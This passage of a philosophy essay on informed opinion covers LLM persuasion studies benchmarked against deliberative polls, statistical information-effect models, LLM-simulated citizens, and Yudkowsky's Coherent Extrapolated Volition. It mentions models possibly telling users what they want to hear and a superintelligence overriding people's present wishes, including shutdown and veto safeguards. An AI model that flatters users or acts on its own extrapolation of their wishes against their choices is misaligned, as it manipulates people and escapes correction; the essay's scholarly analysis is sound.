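Hewitt and colleagues propose using the results of deliberative polls to judge how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, change what people think about politics. Some of this influence may be helpful, as when a model explains the details of a complicated tax, and some may be manipulative. People who disagree about taxes will also tend to disagree about which changes of mind are improvements, but Hewitt and colleagues suggest that they could agree on a procedure for judging them. If a conversation with a model moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, this counts in the model's favour. If it moves them in the opposite direction, someone should find out why.

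The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals from 2019 were about taxes and benefits, and those from later America in One Room polls were about energy, climate and voting. The fourth poll, a forum organised with the technology company Meta, was about how chatbots should behave. The researchers knew how much average opinion had changed on each proposal.

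They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States through an online platform and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model. The rest talked to it about travel, to separate the effect of discussing a proposal from the effects of using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The conversations about the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between six and seven messages.

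About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their average change on each proposal was positively associated with the change in the deliberative polls, both for the America in One Room questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The association also held within political parties and among people who began with similar attitudes. Among people who had talked about travel, there was no evidence of an association for either set of questions (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

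These p-values show that there is probably a relationship, but they don't measure how close it is. A model might move people in the same direction as a poll on most proposals but in the opposite direction on a few very important ones. The changes may also have different causes. Someone in Dallas may have changed her mind about benefits because she met a man who depended on them, while someone talking to a model may have changed hers because of a statistic.

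In the original polls, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale, but after conversations with the models it rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas in the polls they had become less so. This increase was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the models may not have caused it.

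Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell people what they want to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do. Meeting an opponent may also have an effect of its own. A Republican who has spent a weekend with Democrats may give more weight to their interests, for roughly the reasons that Kitcher requires mutual engagement, and a private conversation with a model does not involve meeting an opponent.

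The six models had similar effects on opinion, and no difference between them remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants liked some models much more than others, and rated GPT-5 lower than the rest on most of the qualities they were asked about. A model's popularity was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on opinion. All six models date from 2025, and Hewitt and colleagues call their results a snapshot, saying that researchers would need to repeat the work with later models.

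The researchers acknowledge other limits. All the participants were American, and the preference for deliberation comes from a Western liberal tradition that people elsewhere may not share. Poll results also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, the subject of some of the largest shifts in the original event, because the relevant information had changed since 2019. They also advise developers not to train models to reproduce the results of deliberative polls, because a model could match the direction of a poll without having persuaded people with good reasons.

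Hewitt and colleagues' most important concession is that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll does. Suppose the briefing for a poll on caning omitted a large new study showing that the cane makes pupils more violent, and participants became slightly more favourable to caning. A model that described the study accurately might turn people against caning. By the benchmark, the model would have moved people in the wrong direction. Hewitt and colleagues say that penalising a model in such a case would be a mistake, and that researchers should investigate large differences one at a time.

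This concession fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one. If a deliberative poll's outcome determined which opinions were improvements, no model could do better by disagreeing with it. But if a poll can be wrong because it left out a study, its outcome is evidence of what better-informed people would conclude, and a researcher may set it aside when she has stronger evidence.

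## Estimating informed opinion with statistical and language models

A deliberative poll can brief only a few hundred people, and every new question needs another event. Since the 1990s, political scientists have also estimated informed opinion from ordinary surveys, whose respondents already differ in how much they know. A researcher can compare well-informed and poorly informed people of the same age, income and religion, and use the difference to predict what the public would think if everyone knew as much as the best informed.

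### Predicting opinion at full knowledge

Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens did much of the early work. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains Althaus's version. Interviewers ask people for their opinions, record traits such as age, income and religion, and give them a short quiz about politics. The researcher then fits a model of roughly this form:

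> probability of support = F(a + bK + cX + dKX)

K is a person's quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, X stands for her other traits, and F turns any number into a probability. The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of knowledge vary with these traits. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets every respondent's K to 1, leaves X unchanged and averages the new probabilities. Researchers call the difference between this average and actual opinion an information effect.

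Suppose a survey asks whether teachers should be allowed to cane pupils, and half the respondents live in the countryside and half in cities. Support is 0.70 − 0.40K among rural people and 0.50 − 0.10K among urban people, where K is the quiz score. The average score is 0.4 in the countryside, so 54% of rural people support caning. In the cities it is 0.6, so 44% do. Actual national support is therefore 49%. If everyone scored 1, support would fall to 30% in the countryside and 40% in the cities, or 35% overall.

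The researcher could instead have counted only the people with perfect scores. If four-fifths of them lived in cities, their support would be 38%, because rural people would be underrepresented. The model avoids this problem by predicting an informed opinion for every respondent.

In *The Impact of Information Effects*, Althaus (2010) connects the method with an old question about how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx and Burke thought that a group's interests were objective, so an observer could identify them regardless of what its members said they wanted. The statistical method instead starts with what people say they want and changes only what they know, so no one has to specify their interests in advance.

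### What the models predict

In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels compared voters' actual choices in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the choices a model predicted they would have made if "fully informed". The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points between the two. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but presidents seeking re-election still did almost five points better than the model predicted they would have done with fully informed voters.

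Althaus found a similar pattern in policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, full knowledge changed individual opinions by an average of 12.8 points and collective opinion by 6.5. The simulated public was less conservative than the real one on equal rights and the environment, but more conservative on what Althaus called "morality issues." The result on morality issues counts against the assumption that informed people always favour moral reform.

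Differences of this size can decide a close vote. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people in the United Kingdom, with six knowledge questions, to model how people would vote on leaving the European Union if they were informed. In the model, support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. Remain lost the actual referendum with 48.1%. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* reports that other researchers found that informed voting would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

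Ahlstrom-Vij proposes, as an idea for further study, that a country could let everyone vote, use a model to estimate how they would have voted if informed, and count those votes instead. The alienation objection would then apply to real ballots, since a woman who voted to leave might learn that her ballot had counted as a 60% chance of a vote to remain.

### Knowledge or schooling?

The model's estimate of the effect of knowledge can include the effect of something else. Suppose rural people who stayed at school longer score higher on the quiz, but also dislike caning for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as the people they spend time with. Schooling is then a confounder, because it affects both quiz scores and opinions. Teaching the other rural people enough to get perfect scores would not reproduce schooling's other effects on their opinions.

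If half the rural slope reflects schooling, the true effect of knowledge is 0.20 instead of 0.40. Raising the average rural score from 0.4 to 1 then lowers support by 12 points instead of 24.

| Support for caning | Rural | Urban | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 54% | 44% | 49% |
| Predicted at K = 1 | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Predicted at K = 1, corrected for schooling | 42% | 40% | 41% |

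The uncorrected model overestimates the fall in support and wrongly predicts that informed rural people would support caning much less than informed urban people would.

Researchers therefore compare people with the same level of education, but they can match people only on traits they have measured. A survey may record that two women left school at sixteen but not that one of them grew up in a family that argued about politics. Researchers also have to decide which traits to hold fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), in *Do we live in a ‘Post-Truth’ era?*, controls for education because it probably affects both knowledge and opinions. He leaves party membership out of his main models because someone who learns more about politics may change party, and her opinions may change as a result. Holding her party fixed would hide that part of the effect of knowledge on her opinions. The models that included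 party gave almost identical results.

Modelers must choose how much of the actual person to keep, as must theorists who describe an ideal advisor. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that a model with no personal traits would predict only an average effect, not what a particular person would think. But if the model held all her attitudes fixed, knowledge could not change them. He prefers to fix her demographic traits and broad loyalties. This is a reasonable compromise, though someone whose religion depended on a factual mistake would keep that religion in the simulation.

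The prediction may also go beyond the data. If no rural respondent scored above 0.7, the data would cover the fall in support only down to 42%, and the last twelve points of the uncorrected fall would depend on the assumption that the trend stays linear above that score.

One comparison suggests that these problems don't make the method useless. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) applied the method and deliberative polling to the same sample and found that they gave broadly similar estimates. Most shifts in collective opinion were modest, but on a significant minority of issues they were substantial. A deliberative poll doesn't change anyone's schooling, so if schooling explained most of the apparent effect of knowledge, we would expect the estimates to differ more. The two methods could still disagree on particular questions, and both could be wrong in the same direction.

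### What a politics quiz leaves out

Even a model that isolated the effect of quiz knowledge would not show what fully informed people think about caning. A headmaster could answer all four questions in Ahlstrom-Vij's American study without having read any research on punishment, since they asked only which party had held a majority in the House of Representatives and who was Speaker, Vice President and Chief Justice.

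Ahlstrom-Vij defends such questions on the grounds that people who can answer them usually know a lot about politics in general. Quiz scores correlate with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are, and with political participation. But in 2001 Gilens reported that specific facts, such as whether the crime rate was rising, affected people's opinions in ways that general knowledge scores did not capture. The effects were largest among people with the most general knowledge. This suggests that someone with a perfect score may still change her mind about caning when she learns what it does to children.

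Another objection is that quizzes don't measure what Ahlstrom-Vij calls situated knowledge, such as knowing what it is like to go hungry for days or to experience racism. He replies that the model preserves this knowledge because it keeps people's income, race and other traits fixed. But the model doesn't give this knowledge to people who lack it, such as a rich man who has never gone hungry, and full information in the philosophers' sense would require him to have it.

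People who know about politics also know what their own party thinks. If informed people adopt their party's position on caning more reliably than uninformed people do, the model may count this as an effect of information, although those people have learned nothing about children. *Political Knowledge* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2023) rejects the charge that the quizzes are elitist, and argues that even if knowledge makes people dogmatic, dogmatism can protect them from misinformation. But dogmatism could also protect a prejudice from good evidence, so this defence is less helpful to anyone using informed opinion to guide moral improvement.

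### What it means when the gap shrinks

Researchers can apply the method to surveys from different years to compare actual and informed opinion while a society's values are changing. Ahlstrom-Vij did this with American surveys from 2004, 2008, 2012 and 2016 to test the claim that the country had entered a "post-truth" era. He reasoned that if facts had come to matter less, giving people more knowledge would change their opinions less. The questions he examined included same-sex adoption, immigration, gun laws and the death penalty. The information effects on the first three became smaller over the period, which he takes as some evidence for the claim.

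A smaller gap between actual and predicted informed opinion could also be a sign of improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of the public supported same-sex adoption in 2004, and that the model predicted 60% if everyone were informed. If actual support later rose to 60% and the prediction to 62%, the gap would shrink from fifteen points to two because the public had moved towards informed opinion. The gap would also shrink to two points if actual support stayed at 45% and the prediction fell to 47%, but in that case the reason would be that knowledge had stopped making much difference. A researcher therefore has to check which figure moved to decide whether the change was an improvement by the standard of informed opinion.

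### Asking a language model to play the public

Statistical models need a survey that asks about both the issue and the respondents' knowledge. Some researchers hope to do without such a survey by asking large language models to play citizens. An obvious test is whether these language models can reproduce opinions that people already hold.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It covers 84 policy questions and divides the public into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model answered each question twenty times as a member of a group, such as a very conservative white woman. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct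 estimate was closer to the real distribution for 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and the simulated individuals' answers varied far too little. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. The survey also came out before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the results.

Newer models had the same problem in Jang, Min and colleagues' *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The researchers gave six models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, the profiles of 640 imaginary South Koreans and asked them eight questions from national surveys. On average, the models' answers differed from those of real Koreans by 23 to 31 percentage points. For example, 61% of the real respondents preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, but almost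 all of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens did. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups that differed in the real surveys, no model identified the more supportive group more than 51 times. Adding a life story to each profile did not make GPT-6-sol more accurate than it was with only age, sex, education and region.

Multiple-choice answers also leave out people's reasons. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models for social simulation and found that only 11 included any free text. They argue that fixed options can hide minority views and the reasoning behind an answer, which is a serious loss for moral questions. One simulated father may oppose caning because he thinks it doesn't work, and another because he thinks children have a right not to be hit. A multiple-choice survey would record the same answer from both, even though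 new evidence that caning improved behaviour should affect them differently.

### Do simulated citizens listen to one another?

Jang and colleagues also had the simulated Koreans debate in groups of six, with three members starting on each side. Everyone spoke three times. Between 41% and 50% of the participants changed sides, depending on the model, apparently because they persuaded one another.

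To check, the researchers ran the same groups again but let each participant see only its own earlier statements. Still, 39% to 44% changed sides, and in five of the six models the groups ended with almost the same average division of opinion. One could compare these isolated participants to Brandt's father, who reflects alone on the facts. But asking the questions again with no statements in between changed 5% to 30% of answers, so some of the changes of side were probably due to instability.

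A small change to the instructions had a much larger effect than the other participants did. When the researchers added one line reminding GPT-6-sol's participants of their starting positions before they first spoke, the proportion who changed sides fell from about half to almost none. Two other language models rated discussions in which nobody changed sides at least as highly for justification and respect as those in which about half did. A transcript that seems thoughtful is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the simulation considered what the others said.

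### A comparison with people who were informed

A simulation could get current opinion wrong and still predict correctly how information would change it. Testing such predictions requires real people who went through the process the model simulates. Jang and colleagues used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Researchers had surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

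For each model, Jang and colleagues created 498 simulated participants, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of actual respondents. The participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
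|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The simulations failed this test. Information slightly increased support for construction among the real participants who had chosen a side, but reduced it in five of the six models. After the discussion, a majority in every simulation wanted to stop construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it. The models made this error even though all six correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly. Changing the plant's name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result.

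The simulated participants were also surprisingly unlikely to be persuaded by each other. When participants simulated by GPT-6-sol read an unattributed argument against their position, 75% changed sides. Only 18% did when the same argument came from another participant, but 93% did when it was labelled as something they had said themselves. Good deliberation should make people less attached to their own earlier statements.

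The test was in some ways harder for the models than for the real panel, because the simulated participants had no moderators, could not question experts, and read only a few hundred characters from each side. The percentages also leave out undecided people. In the real panel, the undecided share fell from 36% before the event to 3% at the end, so support for construction rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel. Deliberation apparently had its main effect by helping people make up their minds, which the table does not show.

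One poll about nuclear power is too little evidence to conclude that language models can't predict informed opinion. In a better test, researchers would publish predictions for several deliberative polls, including some on moral questions, before the real participants meet. For now, the statistical method has the better record, since Sturgis found that its estimates broadly agreed with the results of deliberation. It also starts from people's actual answers, while a language model has to predict both what people think now and how their views would change.

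Testing the models' predictions about earlier generations would be even harder. A researcher judging the decline of caning might ask a model to answer as a parent from 1960 who has read the later research. The model has learned from text written after attitudes changed, so its answers might reflect the later attitudes, and nobody can now brief a sample of parents from 1960 to check.

### Using models to find arguments

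Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulated deliberation, producing arguments for people to consider. The participants simulated by GPT-6-sol gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statements and 4.1 over the whole debate. Organisers of a poll on caning could use a list of these reasons to find points their advisers had missed, such as the effect of class size on discipline. The researchers had no record of real people's reasons to compare with the simulated ones, so they could not test whether the models leave out what matters to the people concerned.

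Simulations can also help design how people receive arguments. Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, measured what proportion of the available reasons each simulated voter saw in a short list of recommendations. A coordinated group could sharply reduce this proportion by flooding the system. Each simulated voter has a fixed opinion, so the simulator can't predict what anyone would conclude after reading the arguments. But the organisers of an online debate about caning could use it to check whether a well-organised teachers' association might crowd out the pupils' reasons before most people had read them.

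## Coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on an estimate of informed opinion, whereas the public can ignore an estimate that researchers publish. The AI, far more intelligent than any human, would work out what humanity would want if people could think under better conditions, and would then do it where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other writers usually call the proposal CEV.

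He expected a very powerful AI to pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it, however badly they had described it. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought it was harder to build a machine that would safely keep to any goal than to choose a good goal, but the essay is about choosing the goal.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. After opening box A, he would wish he had chosen box B. Giving him box A therefore does not really help him, just as giving milk to the dehydrated Lonnie would not help Lonnie.

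A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide what to do about it. She could tell him where the diamond is, give him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks him how to program one. He would need years of education to answer. His answer might depend on how those years went, and he might not recognise the person he had become. But his present wishes rule out some answers. Even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

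Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a teacher might come to favour either of two codes of discipline, depending on whom she happened to meet. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

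### The four conditions

Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would wish for if people met four conditions. The first is that they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.

The second condition is that they thought faster. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, then realise after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough. Yudkowsky also includes thinking more intelligently, though he warns that this can take the result further from anything the actual person would understand.

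The third is that they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Lewis made a similar distinction when he defined valuing something as desiring to desire it.

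The last condition is that they had grown up farther together. People change one another's minds, and a model of someone who made every decision alone would not capture this influence. The AI would therefore have to simulate something like Kitcher's conversation, although it could leave out influences that people would rather not have, such as the most addictive trash television.

The AI would act only on extrapolated wishes that cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement to counter it. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not decided by majority vote.

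He also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

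### Leaving room for moral change

A team that programmed such an AI in 1900 with the best school rules it could think of might have preserved caning forever. Yudkowsky thought that any fixed list of principles would have this fault, because every generation approves of something that a later one may regard as a crime. He suggested that our own mistakes might include keeping chimpanzees in cages and even sending children to school. He wanted the AI to anticipate our discovery of such mistakes: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

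*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the proposal, written for the reference website Arbital, makes the same point about the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to produce glorious deaths in battle. They could not have listed our values, but they could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and told the machine to look for changes of that kind. The article's three examples of valid directions of change are those that would follow from learning new facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better.

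Asking the machine to predict what people will believe in a thousand years would work less well. The machine's own actions would affect those beliefs, and by then people might have damaged their minds while trying to improve them.

This argument is strong against a list that nobody can revise, but weaker against an AI that follows present instructions and lets people correct it later, since that would not freeze anyone's values either. Extrapolation has the advantage of speed, but the danger is that the AI may predict wrongly. If people would eventually condemn caning, an AI that waits for them will let another generation of children be beaten, while one that correctly predicts the change could stop it now.

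CEV is one of the earliest proposals for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called indirect normativity. Programmers who follow this strategy specify a way of finding out what the AI should value, instead of specifying the values themselves.

### What changed after 2004

Yudkowsky predicted at the start of the essay that a new insight would make it obsolete within about two months, then added that it had taken two days. He had confused two purposes. The first was to find out what humanity would want someone to build, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. The second was to provide a good world to live in, where humanity's extrapolated wishes would set a few basic rules.

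The rules that favour prevention and require broad agreement suit the second purpose, but for the first they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' original procedure with a better one, because people would have to compromise even about whether to keep compromising. He therefore made those rules optional. He left the old passages in the published text to show that he was still working on the problem, and said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

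Yudkowsky did not abandon CEV, but the Arbital article on it describes it as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. Terms such as "know more" involve complicated judgements, and one mistake could be irreversible. The article recommends that a team first build an AI for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

### A goal without a definition of value

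Applied to a single person, CEV closely resembles Railton's ideal advisor. But Railton was defining a person's good, while CEV is a method for choosing what an AI should do. A single counterexample, such as a contented teacher whose advisor recommends death, is therefore a serious objection to Railton's definition but not necessarily to CEV, because a method can be useful even if it sometimes misjudges what a person values.

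Unlike a definition, a method also has to be computable. Firth's account of "wrong" could be correct even if nobody could ever calculate how an omniscient observer would react. But programmers can't just tell a machine to do what is right. As Arbital points out, they need to give it a question that it can compute.

Yudkowsky also has a theory of value, which Arbital mentions separately. He holds that what a person means by "right" is the result of extrapolating that person's present mind. The result stays fixed if the mind later changes, so a drug that made the headmaster love cruelty would not make cruelty right. This theory is a version of the constitutive reading and has the same problems. But someone could reject it and still support CEV, either because extrapolated wishes are good evidence of what is right or because acting on them seems fair to people who disagree.

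### Would humanity's wishes cohere?

The objection that idealized judges would disagree still applies, but an AI can leave disputed questions alone and act on the others. In Arbital's example, people may never agree about pizza toppings, but nearly everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips, so the AI should protect them from that and let them choose their own pizza. This resembles accepting only unanimous verdicts, except that small or half-hearted opposition can't block action.

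An AI that leaves a disputed question alone still favours one side. Suppose extrapolated humanity strongly opposed beatings by teachers but remained divided about smacking at home. The AI might stop the teachers and let parents decide for themselves. Parents who wanted to smack their children could then continue, as one side of the dispute wanted.

Yudkowsky argues that we can expect more agreement than there is now, because hatreds tend to cancel out and the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Hatreds cancel because each side in a conflict wants the other to lose. More knowledge and clearer thinking should also remove disagreements that depend on mistakes. His argument is plausible for feuds, but many moral disagreements don't involve hatred, such as the one about smacking between the grandmother and granddaughter, who both love the child.

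People's extrapolated wishes could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He would allow the programmers to switch the machine off, but not to steer it towards a result they preferred.

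Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who had contributed to the project and let them accept or reject humanity's result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This would deal with the torturers, but it excludes some wishes on moral grounds, as Harsanyi did with sadistic preferences, and gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

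The method of combining wishes creates further risks. In Bostrom's original version of a parliament of conflicting views, the members negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will become dictator at random. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw. Suppose 1% of the members genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If getting nothing counts as 0 and heaven as 1, the other members can expect

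> 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if negotiations fail. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator, and added that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to implement CEV.

### A hidden goal for humanity

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for agreement altogether. They think CEV treats humanity as if it had a hidden goal that an AI could discover, and reduces moral disagreement to misunderstanding, lack of time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. In their view, people who want incompatible things can live together in a society because courts, legislatures and customs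 keep their disagreements from turning into violence.

They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin moral principles, which many cultures share, and the thick, detailed morality of a particular culture. People don't experience the shared principles as more important than the rest of their morality. For example, a villager who keeps watch over the dead for nine nights may feel as strongly about the vigil as about murder. Any morality acceptable to every culture would have to be thin, and an AI that followed only that morality would neglect much of what people care about.

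In a second paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from coercion would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt rather than to seeing something true more clearly.

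Their evidence is that some disagreements persist among people with more education, information and time to think, as they did in the deliberative polls and death penalty courses. But no study has observed people under anything like CEV's conditions, so this evidence makes convergence less likely without showing how much disagreement would remain. It counts most against simply assuming that people would agree.

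Yudkowsky's essay accepts "humanity doesn't want anything coherent" as a possible result, and says that programmers must not force the machine to find agreement where none exists. He does allow them to try a few reasonable definitions of "want" to see whether one produces a coherent answer. This makes a finding of agreement more likely, although he limits the search and would have someone check the result.

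The alternative also has difficulty with moral change. Leibo and colleagues think a well-behaved AI acts in ways its community considers appropriate, and they acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. An AI assistant in a school where everyone approves of caning would have no obvious reason to object to it. The community could change its standards, and the AI would follow, but nobody could judge whether the change was an improvement by asking what the community considers appropriate.

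### Modelling people who know more

Yudkowsky asks an AI that estimates humanity's wishes only for a range of probable results, so it does not need one mind that has lived every life. The AI might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal after a perfect extrapolation, even if it was very unsure about each individual. He also thought that CEV might do little more than give civilization emergency first aid, for which a rough model could be enough.

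This answers the objection that full information is impossible, but not the objection that new experiences change the person who judges. The machine would still have to decide whether a villager's volition includes what she would want after sixty years as a city lawyer. A detailed simulation of her might also be a conscious person, who could suffer, or could die when the simulation ended. Yudkowsky suggests using less detailed models, but worries they could introduce systematic errors, including errors about which simulations are conscious.

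Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer a formal model of the simplest part of extrapolation. A buyer has to choose among several options. U(x) is how good option x would turn out to be by her own standards, and K is everything the AI knows. Left to herself, she picks the option that seems best on her own information. If the AI tells her I, at a certain price, the value of telling her is

> E[U(her choice after learning I) − U(her choice without I) − price | K].

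The "| K" means that the AI calculates this average using all its knowledge, including what it hasn't told her. An AI that always supplied the information with the highest value would act on her extrapolated volition, in the sense of what she would do if she were as well informed as the AI.

In one of their examples, a person can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. If she learns only that legumes are toxic, she will choose rice. If she also learns that boiling removes the toxins, she will choose the boiled legumes, which are better for her than rice. The second fact helps only if she remembers it when she chooses. As with the misleading newspaper report, a machine that stops too early can move away from the informed answer.

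Her standards, U, never change in this model, so it covers the condition that people knew more, but not the conditions that they were more the people they wished they were or had grown up farther together. A grandfather who knows every fact about caning and still thinks disobedient children deserve pain would keep that belief. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also concede that their method for training an AI does not always produce the most valuable information, so even this limited extrapolation is not yet fully solved.

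### When the machine acts on an alien verdict

Alienation is a more serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) than for a moral theory, because the villagers can ignore an ideal observer who condemns their vigil but could not ignore a superintelligence that stopped them from holding it.

Yudkowsky thought nobody should claim to follow a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He allowed a machine to extrapolate further, to a medium distance, where the person would agree after a long education. He would accept guidance from incomprehensible future selves only if people could understand the reason for doing so.

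He also denied that CEV would have any moral authority. If it did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, and he thought the machine should help people without arguing with them. The villagers could therefore go on believing in the vigil, but the practice itself would not necessarily be protected. The rule that a distant wish should have less influence would protect it better, but two days after writing that rule, he demoted it and others to optional additions.

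Yudkowsky preferred to start with a collective procedure rather than let each person's extrapolated wishes govern that person's own life. He reasoned that the collective could later decide to give everyone this freedom, while separate individuals might never be able to change the rules between them. He also worried about infants, whose present minds contain no wish to become adults. A collective procedure would count other people's concern for the nine-year-old waiting for the cane, but it might also count other people's distaste against the mourners.

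Letting people inspect the result before the machine acts would not fully solve the problem. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have found interracial marriage disgusting. If they had seen the society of 2000, some might have wondered whether slavery should end. He concludes that any much better future will contain something that horrifies us, so horror alone does not justify a veto. But horror could still be a sign that the machine has made a terrible mistake.

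He therefore considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital uses the Greeks again to explain the dilemma. If they inspected the result, they might reject it for having too few glorious deaths, but if they virtuously refused to look, a programming error might turn their world into paperclips.

### Who chooses the first procedure?

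CEV is officially defined as extrapolating humanity's wishes in the way people would wish. The machine needs some procedure before it can find out what people would choose, even though this definition appears to let humanity choose the idealizing conditions. Yudkowsky recognizes that you can't begin by asking which definition of wisdom you would accept if you were wiser. He would first imagine a person with more knowledge and faster thought, ask that person to define wisdom, and then repeat the process with that definition.

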